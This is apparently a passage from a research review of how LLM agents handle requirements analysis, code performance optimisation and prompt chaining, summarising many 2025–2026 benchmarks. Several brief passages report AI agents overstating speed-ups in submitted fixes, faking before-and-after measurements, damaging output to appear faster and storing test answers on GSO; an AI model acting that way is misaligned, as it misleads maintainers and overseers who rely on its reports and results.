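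Missing context explains some wrong acceptances, but more context wouldn't have fixed most of the errors. Crupi and colleagues repeated their analysis on functions that depend only on the language's standard library. The models had all the context they needed to judge these functions, but did no better.

### Shared words instead of dependencies

A model asked whether one thing depends on another may instead answer the easier question of whether they mention the same things. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o was given planned changes to a satellite communication system and asked which of the system's 192 written requirements each change would affect. Its false alarms often came from terms that the change and a requirement shared.

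One example is a plan to replace SNMP, a protocol for managing networks, with a newer technology. The change affects the requirements about managing the system internally. Another requirement also mentions SNMP, but the change doesn't affect it because it concerns how the system works with other systems. A model that matches words would wrongly count that requirement as affected.

Matching words also makes models miss cases. One change referred to an "EMC guideline" (electromagnetic compatibility), and GPT-4o missed the affected requirements about environmental conditions, which didn't mention the guideline by name.

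Over 11 changes with 33 affected requirements in total, the results depended heavily on how the researchers asked:

| Way of asking | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requirements in one prompt | 23 | 10 | 9 | 72% |
| Second look at those not selected, then a filter | 28 | 5 | 30 | 48% |
| The same, with definitions from Wikipedia | 30 | 3 | 35 | 46% |
| One requirement per prompt | 33 | 0 | 252 | 12% |

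When asked about one requirement at a time, GPT-4o found everything, but mostly because it answered "yes" far more often. It had no other requirements to compare each one with, so it may have treated any connection as important.

Etezadi and colleagues also tried 64 versions of the prompt on two sets of requirements. For the two models they analysed in detail, explaining what change impact analysis is and what a change request may contain improved results on both sets. Telling the models to look for indirect links and related words helped mainly on the satellite system, where the connections were less obvious. On a mobile service with more explicit requirements, it produced extra false alarms.

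### How much clearer requirements help

Clearer requirements can fix errors that come from vagueness. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-3.5 ask experienced programmers questions, it corrected 8 of the 11 defects caused by ambiguous terms. But the programmers' answers account for only part of the overall improvement. Including more of the surrounding code in the prompt and splitting the task in two raised the share of first attempts that passed the tests from 52.7% to 71.2%, and adding the programmers' answers raised it to 74.5%. *SWE-Clar* (2026) reports that asking clarifying questions also helped nine much newer models building software for clients, but the models still did worse than when they had the complete requirements from the start.

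A model may replace a requirement with a different one even when the original is clear. In each of its 291 tasks, *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave four current agents one written requirement and an example program, and asked them to write checks that accept any program meeting the requirement and reject any that doesn't. The instructions told the agents to follow the requirement, not the example. The agents' checks missed a violation in 18% to 35% of tasks and rejected a valid program in 15% to 27%.

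The researchers then repeated 100 of the tasks with an example program that violated the requirement. The table shows the share of tasks in which the checks judged every test program correctly.

| Agent | Correct example | Faulty example |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6-sol) | 65% | 46% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 52% | 21% |
| OpenCode (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 52% | 28% |
| OpenCode (GLM-5.3) | 68% | 39% |

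The requirement was the same in both columns, so vagueness can't explain the drop. The agents had partly replaced the requirement with whatever the example did. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found the same tendency when models translated requirements into formal logic. When a specification wrongly approved faulty code, it was usually because the model had followed the code.

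Having the model restate the requirement first might counteract this, but the evidence is mixed. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, told models to list a program's obligations and then check the code against each one. The share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted rose from 52.4% to 72.0% on HumanEval but fell from 63.7% to 48.3% on MBPP. Another prompt told the model to describe the required behaviour and the code's behaviour separately, then compare them. It raised the shares to 85.4% on HumanEval and 68.9% on MBPP. However, all these programs were correct, so a prompt that simply made GPT-4o more lenient would have scored just as well.

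Running the code gives firmer evidence. In their 2026 study, Jin and Chen tested both the original program and the model's proposed correction, and overturned the model's rejection if the original passed. On MBPP, this cut GPT-4o's wrong rejections from 88.7% to 40.0%, while wrong acceptances rose only from 0% to 0.4%. But the method relies partly on the benchmark's own tests, and someone who has tests that good needs a model's verdict less.

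*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that putting every requirement into one prompt made results worse, because models struggled to follow so many instructions at once. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports that stating a constraint explicitly and stressing its importance helped only somewhat in long sessions, and the highest retention for any type of constraint was 36%. It's probably safer for the software running the agent to store the criterion separately and add it to the last prompt.

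If PerfSense's last prompt included such a criterion, the wording should define what counts as sensitive without urging the model to be strict or thorough. Researchers would also need to check the effect on sensitive and insensitive settings separately, because a stated minimum might make GPT-3.5 answer "no" more often for both kinds.

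## Misjudged performance impact: why reading code is not enough

An agent may have the right code in its context window and a precise question that states the workload and the 5% threshold, and still misjudge how much that code affects the whole program's running time. Wang and colleagues attribute only 10.0% of PerfSense's errors, including the one about Batik's background colour, to misjudged performance impact. The problem is easier to see in studies where agents have to make software faster, because changing code that hardly affects running time produces no speed-up.

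### Cost, calls and share of the running time

The time a program spends in a function is the cost of one call multiplied by the number of calls. Dividing that by the total running time gives the function's share, p. If the function becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole program:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a function takes 2% of a program's running time and an agent makes it ten times as fast. The whole program then runs 1 / (0.98 + 0.002) ≈ 1.018 times as fast, a gain of less than 2%. Deleting the function would gain only about 2%. If a function takes half of the running time, making it 1.2 times as fast speeds up the program by 9%.

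Slowdowns have no such limit. If a bad setting makes the same function, which takes 2% of the running time, ten times slower, the total running time rises by 18%. The setting would count as performance-sensitive at a 5% threshold, even though speeding up the function could save at most 2%.

The share also depends on the workload, even when the code is the same. In the invented order program, `safe_mode` makes every save wait for Java's `force`. Suppose each wait takes 5 milliseconds. A job that runs for an hour and saves 100 orders spends half a second waiting, about 0.01% of its time. A job that saves 360,000 orders in an hour spends 30 minutes waiting, and turning `safe_mode` off would halve its running time.

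| Quantity | What the source code shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per call | The operations the programmer wrote | Operations the compiler adds or removes, and waiting for disks, networks and other requests |
| Number of calls | Loops and calling functions | How often the data or the users trigger them |
| Workload | Perhaps a test or an example | What people do with the program |
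| Share of running time | Nothing directly | The cost of everything else the program does |
| Build and hardware | Build scripts and default values | The machine, and the options someone chooses when starting the program |

### The same code at different speeds

How a program is built and run can matter more than its code. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, gave agents 32 scientific programs to speed up and then reran some of the results under other conditions. The same version of GROMACS, which simulates molecules, ran at 0.29 to 2.12 times the speed of the original, depending on how the researchers built and started it. With instructions that process several numbers at once, it was more than twice as fast as the original on four threads but slower on one.

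Another agent rewrote Palabos, a fluid simulator, to run on several threads. With the default thread count, which was based on all 192 processors of the host machine, the program took 11 minutes. With four threads it took 1.5 seconds.

The measured speed-up can also depend on input size. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) timed a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on inputs of different sizes. The speed-up grew with the input and reached about 100 times on the largest ones. Someone who tried the patch only on a small example would have badly underestimated its effect on large inputs.

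One change can alter how much another speeds up a program, but Amdahl's law assumes that nothing else changes. In a program that simulates quantum circuits, an agent delayed loading some large libraries until the program needed them. Alone, this made the program only 1.01 times as fast, because it still needed the libraries on every run. A second change sent more circuits to a simpler simulator that doesn't use those libraries. With that change in place, delaying the loading made the program about 6.4 times as fast. Together, the two changes made it about 9.6 times as fast, whereas their separate effects would suggest about 1.5.

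An agent can also improve a function that the program never calls. While working on HPL, a test of computing speed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash optimised the file `HPL_dgemm.c`. It then compared the compiled programs and found them identical, because HPL called a different function, `cblas_dgemm`. An agent that only read the code could easily have reported success.

Such dependencies seem to be common. Liu and colleagues estimate from a sample of session records that in 52% of 480 runs, the agent's tools showed that an optimisation's speed or correctness depended on build settings, runtime settings or the code path the program took.

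### Counting operations from the source alone

In *Counting Without Running*, Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can predict the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) that a single function performs. They used 577 GPU kernels, which are functions that a graphics processor runs in many copies at once. The models had to predict separate counts for single precision and for double precision, which uses twice as many bits. A profiler, a tool that records what a program does as it runs, supplied the correct counts.

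The models received all the source code, the compilation commands, the program's inputs and the number of copies to run, so they had much of the workload information that source code normally lacks. There were 204 "easy" kernels, where the source determines the count, and 373 "hard" ones, where, for instance, the compiler adds operations or a branch depends on values in memory.

Part of the task was to say whether a kernel performs each kind of operation. The table gives a correlation score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

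| Model | Easy kernels | Hard kernels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.00 | 0.81 |

For the counts themselves, the researchers averaged the error on a logarithmic scale:

error = mean of |log₁₀(x + 1) − log₁₀(y + 1)|,

where x is the prediction and y the true count. An error of 1 means that predictions are typically off by a factor of ten. On easy kernels, the two newer models were close to 0. On hard kernels that use both precisions, their error for single-precision operations was about 6.5, or a factor of 3 million.

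That figure sounds worse than it is. Nearly all these kernels divide double-precision numbers, and NVIDIA's compiler uses a single-precision instruction for this that doesn't appear in the source. The models usually answered that there were no single-precision operations, so the error reflects the actual count, typically around 3 million. In a kernel that performs billions of other operations, missing these might hardly affect an estimate of the running time.

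An expert who knows how NVIDIA implements division could have counted these operations without running anything, and a larger model might too. GPT-5 mini also did surprisingly well on kernels whose only serious complication was a data-dependent branch, where its error of about 0.02 corresponds to roughly 5%. So models can often estimate the work in one function when they know its inputs, but that estimate doesn't show whether the function matters to the whole system.

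### Sixty-five slowed-down systems

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, tested agents on microservice applications, which are made of many small programs that call one another over a network. A single click by a user may involve several of these programs. To build their benchmark, MicroPerf-Bench, the researchers produced 65 slower versions of seven open-source applications, for example by replacing one network call with many small ones or by making several services share a database.

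The agents received the complete code and a script that simulates user traffic, and had two hours to make the system faster. Nobody told them where the problem was. They could run the traffic script, but their instructions didn't tell them to measure anything. An agent's score is the share of the added delay that it removed:

score = 100 × (L_D − L_O) / (L_D − L_R), limited to the range from 0 to 100.

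Here L_D is the average response time of the slowed-down system, L_R is the original system's average response time, and L_O is the average for the agent's version. In a banking application, the added fault raised the response time from 9.22 to 13.81 milliseconds. Cutting it to 11.5 milliseconds would have scored about 50. One agent scored 100 by cutting it to 9.04 milliseconds. It merged three unnecessary services back into another and combined database queries. Changes that failed the application's tests or broke the rules, for instance by switching off security checks, scored 0.

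Three models in three agent programs made nine configurations. Each attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,755 runs. The average scores were:

| Model | OpenCode | OpenHands | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 40.2 | 42.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 31.8 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4 | 29.8 | 23.4 |

The best configuration removed 42.0% of the added delay on average. Only 16.7% of all runs restored the original speed, and 982 runs scored 0. In 48.7% of these zero-score runs, the agent's changes were correct and within the rules but didn't make the system faster. The rest broke a rule, failed a test, didn't build or start, or ran out of time. For GLM-5.2, the strongest model overall, 67.6% of zero scores came from correct changes that didn't speed up the system.

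Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is working out where the time goes. In one of their cases, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Pro sensibly merged seven network calls into one in a 13-service media application. It also looked at five cache reads, which were protected by a lock that let only one request through at a time. It called the reads "cheap" and left them alone. But under heavy traffic, every request had to queue for that lock, which caused a 141-fold slowdown. After the agent's changes, the average response still took almost six seconds, and the run scored 0.

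The agent was probably right about how long a read takes, but it misjudged how long requests would wait, which depends on how many arrive together. If each request holds a lock for 1 millisecond and 500 arrive at once, the last one waits half a second. Reading the traffic script would have shown the agent roughly how many requests to expect, and running it would have shown the delay.

### Giving an agent a profile

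The researchers then gave Claude Code, running Qwen3.7-Max, a tool that runs the traffic, profiles the services and traces individual requests through the system. The agent attempted each of the 65 tasks once.

| | Without the tool (mean of three runs) | With the tool (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 39.4 | 47.7 |
| Runs with any improvement | 45.6% | 58.5% |
| Runs that restored the original speed | 22.6% | 30.8% |

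The three runs without the tool scored between 37.9 and 40.2, so luck alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 8 points. Still, one run isn't much evidence, and another configuration's scores varied by nearly 12 points between runs. The effect also differed across the seven applications. Scores rose a good deal on two, fell on two, and didn't change on one.

A hotel-booking task shows how the tool could help. Without it, the agent scored 0 twice and 75.3 once. In the two failed runs, it read the code and decided that too many small network calls were the main problem. With the tool, it compared two versions of the system under load and measured 22.2 seconds for one and 10.8 milliseconds for the other, which pointed to a shared database. It then repaired both faults and scored 88.8.

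The tool didn't improve the model's programming ability, so the gain must have come from better information or from measuring more often. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the agent could have run the traffic script without the tool but may not have done so. Even with the tool, more than half of the added delay remained on average.

### Agents that knew where to look

*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing a bottleneck to agents is enough for them to speed up the code. It used 54 real improvements to vLLM and SGLang, two systems that run language models on GPUs. Each agent received the description and the code as it was before the improvement, but not the solution. The researchers compared the agent's version with the human expert's, and had a language model judge whether both had changed the same part of the code.

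They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5, and a third agent, TRAE, with each of these models. Adding up the four gives:

| System | Attempts | Right place, about as fast as the expert or faster | Right place, fell short | Wrong place, about as fast or faster | Wrong place, fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 156 | 44 | 82 | 12 | 18 |
| SGLang | 60 | 41 | 16 | 3 | 0 |

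The agents worked on the right part of the code in 183 of 216 attempts, but fell short of the expert in 98 of those. These 98 were most of the 116 attempts that fell short. In the 15 attempts that matched the expert while working on the wrong part, the agent had either found a different way to speed up the program or made it faster by damaging its output. The researchers checked for damaged output separately.

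Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 4 of 15 SGLang tasks in Claude Code, compared with 12 of 15 in TRAE, but on vLLM it did better in Claude Code. On MicroPerf-Bench, no difference between the agent programs was statistically significant when scores were averaged over the models.

Results from *SWE-Opt* also suggest that knowing which function to improve isn't enough. It contains 102 past improvements to Python data libraries, and each task description names the function. With GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash, the OpenCode agent wrote patches that passed the correctness tests in 84% to 94% of tasks, but running time changed by more than measurement noise in only 15% to 18% of tasks. The human experts' changes measurably helped in 93%.

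### Why the two explanations differ

Zhang and colleagues attribute agents' failures mainly to the search for the bottleneck, while Nangia and colleagues attribute them mainly to the repair. Much of this disagreement comes from how they set up their tests.

| | MicroPerf-Bench | ISO-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns about the problem | The system is too slow; a script simulates its traffic | A description of the bottleneck |
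| Evidence about whether it found the right place | Whether the response time fell | A model's comparison of its patch with the expert's |
| What counts as failure | No improvement, or a broken rule or test | More than 5% behind the expert, or a crash |

The agent can largely work out where to look from the description in ISO-Bench, so a high rate of "right place" is unsurprising. The definition of "right place" is also broad, since it includes changes to another part of the same module.

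The benchmarks also define failure differently. Suppose an expert cuts a delay from 100 milliseconds to 50, and an agent cuts it to 60. The agent would score 80 on MicroPerf-Bench, but it would fail on ISO-Bench because its delay is 20% longer than the expert's. Some of the 98 attempts that "fell short" may therefore have been useful improvements.

MicroPerf-Bench has the opposite weakness. A correct change that doesn't improve performance may be in the wrong place or may be a poor repair in the right place, and the failure categories don't distinguish the two. The profiling experiment is better evidence that search was a problem, because extra measurements raised the agent's score while its model and programming skills stayed the same.

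Whether agents fail more often at finding a performance problem or at fixing it probably also depends on the software. Speeding up GPU code can require difficult programming even when the goal is clear, while removing an unnecessary lock may take a few lines once someone has noticed that it matters.

### Running agents' claims again

Outside benchmarks, agents often state how much faster their changes make a program. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents submitted to open-source projects up to October 2025. For some of these fixes, they built the program with and without the change and measured the difference in performance.

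| Fixes rerun | Claim held | Some gain, but less than claimed | Claim didn't hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 that projects had rejected | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 30 that projects had accepted | 18 | 3 | 9 |

For the rejected fixes, a claim held if the measured improvement was at least half the claimed improvement. For example, a fix claimed to double the speed had to make the program at least 1.5 times as fast. The median fix made it 1.02 times as fast. Of the 13 fixes whose claims didn't hold, six made the program slower, five made no difference, one crashed and one didn't contain the change described.

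One agent claimed it had made a function for removing duplicate file paths two to seven times faster, but with 1,000 paths the function ran at 0.4 times its old speed. Another agent added a cache to an extension for Blender, a 3D graphics program, and made one test 57 times slower. That agent had published before-and-after measurements, but both came from the same version of the code.

The two rows of the table aren't directly comparable. The researchers tested the accepted fixes more strictly, running each version 12 times at three workload sizes, while the rejected fixes got three runs each. For 16 of the 23 rejected fixes, Claude Opus had to invent a workload, which may not have been the one the original fix targeted. Neither sample is representative of all 1,262 fixes. But the results show that a project's approval is weak evidence of a speed-up. Of the 30 accepted fixes, 14 also changed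 the program's behaviour on some inputs that its tests didn't cover.

Maintainers can expose a weak performance claim by asking how much of the running time the function takes up. When Copilot cached some values in a graphics extension for the game Skyrim, a reviewer asked what this would save in practice. Copilot then wrote that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". Only 3% of the discussions about rejected fixes include a request for a measurement.

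### What the newest models can do

Most of the agents in these studies are not the strongest available, and scores on performance tasks have risen quickly. GSO, a benchmark of 102 optimisation tasks from real projects, shows this trend. A model succeeds on a task if it achieves at least 95% of the human expert's speed-up. When Shetty, Jain and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *GSO* in 2025, every model scored below 5% on a single attempt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page, which doesn't yet cover the GPT-6 or Claude 5 models, lists 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, 40.2% for GPT-5.5 and 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

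These scores should be read with some caution because most of the experts' patches didn't meet GSO's rules in every rerun. Top models also sometimes use tricks such as storing the answers to a test, so GSO's leaderboard has a separate score that penalises these tricks.

*Accelerate Bench* includes newer models. Agents had eight hours per program. They chose what to change and could repeatedly run a public test that reports the running time. The main score is the average share of the running time they saved, with 0 for an incorrect program.

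| Model | Running time saved | Tasks at least 1.25 times faster | Tasks at least twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 78% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 75% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.9% | 63% | 34% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.0% | 47% | 38% |

The GPT models ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code. Anthropic's safety system stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three tasks, which count as failures. The model saved 65.6% on the remaining 29 tasks.

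Claude Sonnet 5.5 sped up every program by at least a quarter, so it must have found code that affected performance in each one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, two of the three models tested on MicroPerf-Bench, saved only about half as much time. Stronger models would probably have recovered more than 42% of the delay on MicroPerf-Bench, although problems spread over several services may be harder than problems in a single program.

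The weaker models' mistakes on *Accelerate Bench* resemble the earlier ones. Across all 16 agents tested, 472 of 512 final programs were correct, but 126 of the correct ones were less than 1.25 times as fast as the original.

### How much measuring helps

The clearest figure in favour of measuring performance comes from Garg and co-authors (2025), cited by Qi and colleagues. Having an agent benchmark its own fixes raised its success rate on 81 performance bugs in .NET software from 3% to 20%.

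The evidence from *Accelerate Bench* is less certain. In an analysis of 480 runs by five weaker agents, the share that produced a correct program at least 1.25 times as fast rose with the amount of measuring:

| Measuring during the run | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None detected | 61 | 11.5% |
| Timing only | 251 | 37.1% |
| Profiling | 168 | 44.6% |

But some tasks are easier to measure, and some models measure more often. After adjusting for both, Liu and colleagues found that timing added 4.4 percentage points to the average score, with a 95% interval from −4.0 to 12.8, so the benefit could be zero. Nearly every agent measured something, which leaves few runs without measurement for comparison, and the agents in those runs may have got some of the same information from the public test.

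Telling agents to measure doesn't guarantee a good diagnosis either. Epoch AI's *GSO* page reproduces the benchmark's prompt, which tells the agent to write a timing script, run it, edit the code and run the script again. With this prompt, early models still tried to parallelize Python operations that only one thread can run at a time. A timing script shows whether a change helped, but a profile is more useful for choosing the next change because it also shows where the remaining time goes.

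Measurements can mislead as well. Qi and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Mytkowicz and co-authors in which irrelevant details, such as the order in which a program's parts were linked, could turn an apparent speed-up into a slowdown. The procedure Qi and colleagues use for accepted fixes is a reasonable model for agents: alternate between the old and new versions, repeat each many times and use several input sizes. An agent should also confirm that the two versions differ, which would have caught the mistakes in both HPL and the Blender extension.

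Measuring every setting would defeat the purpose of a tool like PerfSense, but profiling takes much less computation. One profiled run of Cassandra under a realistic workload would show the share of time spent in each function, and PerfSense could add those figures to the code it already collects for each setting.

A low share still wouldn't prove that a setting is harmless. If `safe_mode` is off by default, a profile of the order program contains no calls to `force`, yet turning the setting on could double the running time. The profile gives an upper bound on the time the program could save if a function were faster, but it can't show how much time a different value would add. PerfSense could use a high share as a reason to label a setting "sensitive", but if the share were low, it would still have to read the code and work out what happens when the value changes.

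## Prompt chaining: what splitting the task changes

Some of PerfSense's prompts add new code to the context window, such as the source of `create`. Others have the model reason further about code it already has, for example by describing what `initKeyCache` does. A system can do either without the other, and they help with different errors. Adding code can correct an answer that was wrong because the model never saw the relevant function. Dividing the reasoning into steps can't supply missing code, but it may help a model that has everything it needs and still draws the wrong conclusion.

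### A chain that fetches and a chain that divides

In the pseudocode below, `ask` sends one prompt to the model. This is a simplified version of PerfSense's chain, which fetches code between prompts:

```
code  = find_code(setting)
notes = [ask("Review this code", code)]
repeat:
    name = ask("Which other method do you need?", code, notes)
    if name is empty: leave the loop
    source = fetch(name)
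    notes.add(source, ask("Review this method", source))
label = ask("Sensitive or insensitive?", code, notes)
```

The loop ends when the model names no further method, which may be before it has seen everything relevant. A practical version also needs a limit on rounds, because some models keep naming more.

The next chain only divides the reasoning. It comes from katIA, a tool that predicts which code a programmer will have to change after a first edit:

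```
evidence = ask("Which items must change, and why?",
               bug_report, edit, candidates)
revised  = ask("Correct the list using this evidence",
               edit, candidates, evidence)
answer   = ask("Put the list in this format", revised)
```

This chain always stops after three prompts. It never fetches anything, so information missing from the first prompt stays missing unless the model can guess it.

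### PerfSense with parts removed

Wang and colleagues tested five versions of PerfSense. The simplest gives the model only the method that uses the setting's value. The others add chained retrieval, DevAgent's summary of the code, or both, and one uses the summary without the code. The table shows recall for each program.

| Program | Code only | Code and retrieval | Summary only | Code and summary | Full version |
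|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 73.4% | 77.1% | 74.5% | 73.1% | 82.3% |
| DConverter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prevayler | 72.5% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 79.5% | 92.5% |
| Batik | 45.0% | 57.5% | 32.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Catena | 60.0% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| Sunflow | 50.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 89.5% | 80.0% |
| H2 | 50.0% | 63.6% | 67.3% | 72.7% | 78.2% |

The averages below also come from the published precision and recall, as do the estimates of how many settings each version got right and wrong in a typical run. The seven programs have 118 sensitive settings and 109 insensitive ones.

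| Version | Mean precision | Mean recall | Sensitive settings found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 59.2% | 64.4% | 81 | 52 |
| Code and retrieval | 56.3% | 76.3% | 90 | 65 |
| Summary only | 58.1% | 78.0% | 88 | 61 |
| Code and summary | 59.7% | 77.4% | 87 | 55 |
| Full version | 61.5% | 83.5% | 97 | 58 |

Adding chained retrieval to the code-only version raised mean recall by 12 percentage points but did not make the model more accurate. The model answered "sensitive" more often, finding about 8 more sensitive settings and raising about 13 more false alarms.

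Retrieval helped more when the model also had a summary. With retrieval added to the code and summary, the model found about 10 more sensitive settings and raised 3 more false alarms. GPT-3.5 may have made poor use of extra methods until it had a description of the code they belonged to. The differences are small, though, and more than half of the settings come from Cassandra.

On Cassandra alone, the full version was no more accurate than the code-only version (roughly 64% versus 65%). It found about 7 more of the sensitive settings but raised about 8 more false alarms.

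The summary-only version is perhaps the most surprising, because it adds no new code, yet its mean recall was 14 points higher than the code-only version's. The summary prompt asks about possible performance problems, so the summary is bound to discuss performance. That could help the model notice a real problem, but it could also make a harmless setting look like one. The extra false alarms suggest that it did some of both.

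Wang and colleagues say that prompt chaining improves recall by 10% to 30%. The differences in their results are mostly relative changes, not percentage points. For Batik, they list the code-only recall of 45% as 30.76% lower than the full version's 65%, a gap of 20 points. The code-only version lacks the summaries as well as the retrieval. Removing only chained retrieval from the full version lowers recall by 5 to 15 points on five programs and doesn't change it on DConverter.

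Removing retrieval raised recall on Sunflow from 80% to 89.47%, but this is a difference of only one or two answers and isn't evidence that retrieval does harm. Sunflow has four sensitive settings, which makes 20 answers over five runs. A recall of 80% is 16 out of 20, while 89.47% matches 17 out of 19, so one answer seems to be missing.

### katIA: the same information in one prompt or three

PerfSense's full chain both fetches code and divides the reasoning, so the effects of these two changes are hard to separate. Stengg and colleagues kept the information the same in their tests of katIA. katIA starts with ordinary program analysis, which lists everything directly connected to the edited code. The list includes the callers of an edited method and the methods it calls, or the methods that read or write an edited field.

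Gemini 2.5 Flash then corrects the list by removing items and adding missing ones. It receives the edit, the bug report that led to it and the names on the list, but it can't open the repository. One version of katIA does all this in a single prompt. The other uses the three prompts shown above, each assigned to a separate "agent".

The table gives results for 263 commits, with the median resources used per commit. The scores are averages over commits, so F1 can be lower than both precision and recall.

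| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program analysis alone | 15.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% | none | none | not reported |
| One prompt | 31.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% | 1,235 | 0.048 cents | 0.6 s |
| Three prompts | 32.9% | 33.8% | 29.1% | 6,462 | 0.626 cents | 11.2 s |

The single prompt doubled the precision of the original list but left its recall almost unchanged, so it mainly removed wrong entries. The three prompts kept that precision and raised recall by nearly 11 points. They used 5.2 times as many tokens and cost 13 times as much, though still less than a cent per commit. A programmer who would otherwise search for the affected code by hand would probably accept that price.

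The one-point gain in precision depends on how Stengg and colleagues match names. For the scores above, a match requires the full name of each piece of code, including its package and the types of a method's parameters. If only the class and short name have to match, precision falls from 39.9% with one prompt to 37.8% with three, while recall still rises from 26.7% to 38.0%. With a single prompt, the model seems to have sometimes identified the right method but written its full name incorrectly.

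Switching to Qwen3 Coder Plus with a single prompt achieved about half the gain from splitting the task, with a recall of 28.6% and a precision of 32.2%. But Qwen was much less consistent than Gemini. It gave identical results in all three repetitions for only 110 of the 263 commits, while Gemini did so for 262 with one prompt and all 263 with three prompts.

Even with the three prompts, Gemini missed about two-thirds of the affected code. Program analysis supplies only direct connections, and Gemini can't look up the rest. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret because the labels are uncertain. When three people labelled the same 100 commits, the code that any two of them marked as affected overlapped by only 51% on average. Both versions were scored against the same labels, however.

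### Splitting the task or thinking for longer

katIA's test rules out new code as the reason for the improvement, but not extra computation. With a median time of 0.6 seconds, the single prompt can have produced little more than the list itself. The chain first had to write down evidence for each item. Perhaps one prompt asking for the same evidence before the list would have done as well. Stengg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the gain came from dividing the prompt, the structured evidence, the additional calls or the agent setup as a whole.

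Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran the kind of control that katIA lacks. They compared a single prompt with several ways of splitting the task, all under the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. In the version closest to katIA, a planner splits the question into steps, a separate call works on each, and a last call combines the results. The questions, such as where the founder of a particular company was born, required several facts about the world. The table shows average accuracy for four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on two sets of questions.

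| Limit on thinking tokens | One prompt | Sequential chain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% |

The chain did better only at the smallest limit, where the models had almost no room to reason. katIA's single prompt may have left similarly little room.

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect a single prompt to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single prompt contains, and M the messages that one step passes to the next. Because M comes from C, the data processing inequality gives

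I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Put simply, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An ideal reader would therefore never do worse with the original.

Real models don't make perfect use of their input, so they may do better with a short, accurate summary than with a long, confusing original. When the researchers replaced 70% of the input tokens with random ones, the chain did better than the single prompt, but at 30% it did worse. Adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic narrowed the single prompt's lead but didn't eliminate it.

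The theorem also doesn't cover a chain that fetches code. When PerfSense requests `create`, it gets information that the first prompt didn't contain, so M no longer comes from C alone.

In one set of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 right with the single prompt but wrong with the chain, and 72 the other way round. With the chain, the model considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to a right answer it had missed with the single prompt and sometimes to a wrong one. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final response.

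Whether splitting helps also seems to depend on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) uses programming tasks that require a formal proof that the program is correct, and compares an agent that works straight through each task with a system that divides it into subgoals. Dividing the task worked better with Gemini 3 but worse with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

### How errors carry forward

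Every additional step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a chain has n steps, each step is right with probability q, and a single wrong step spoils the final answer. The chance of success is then qⁿ. For ten steps that are each 95% reliable, it is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

Raising the reliability of each step to 99% raises a ten-step chain's chance of success to about 90%. If each step succeeds with probability q, the chain's chance of success falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(q) steps, which is about 13 steps at 95% reliability and 69 at 99%.

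This calculation assumes that each step is as reliable as the one before and that no later step repairs a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether reliability stays constant. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. When the models answered without thinking first, all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

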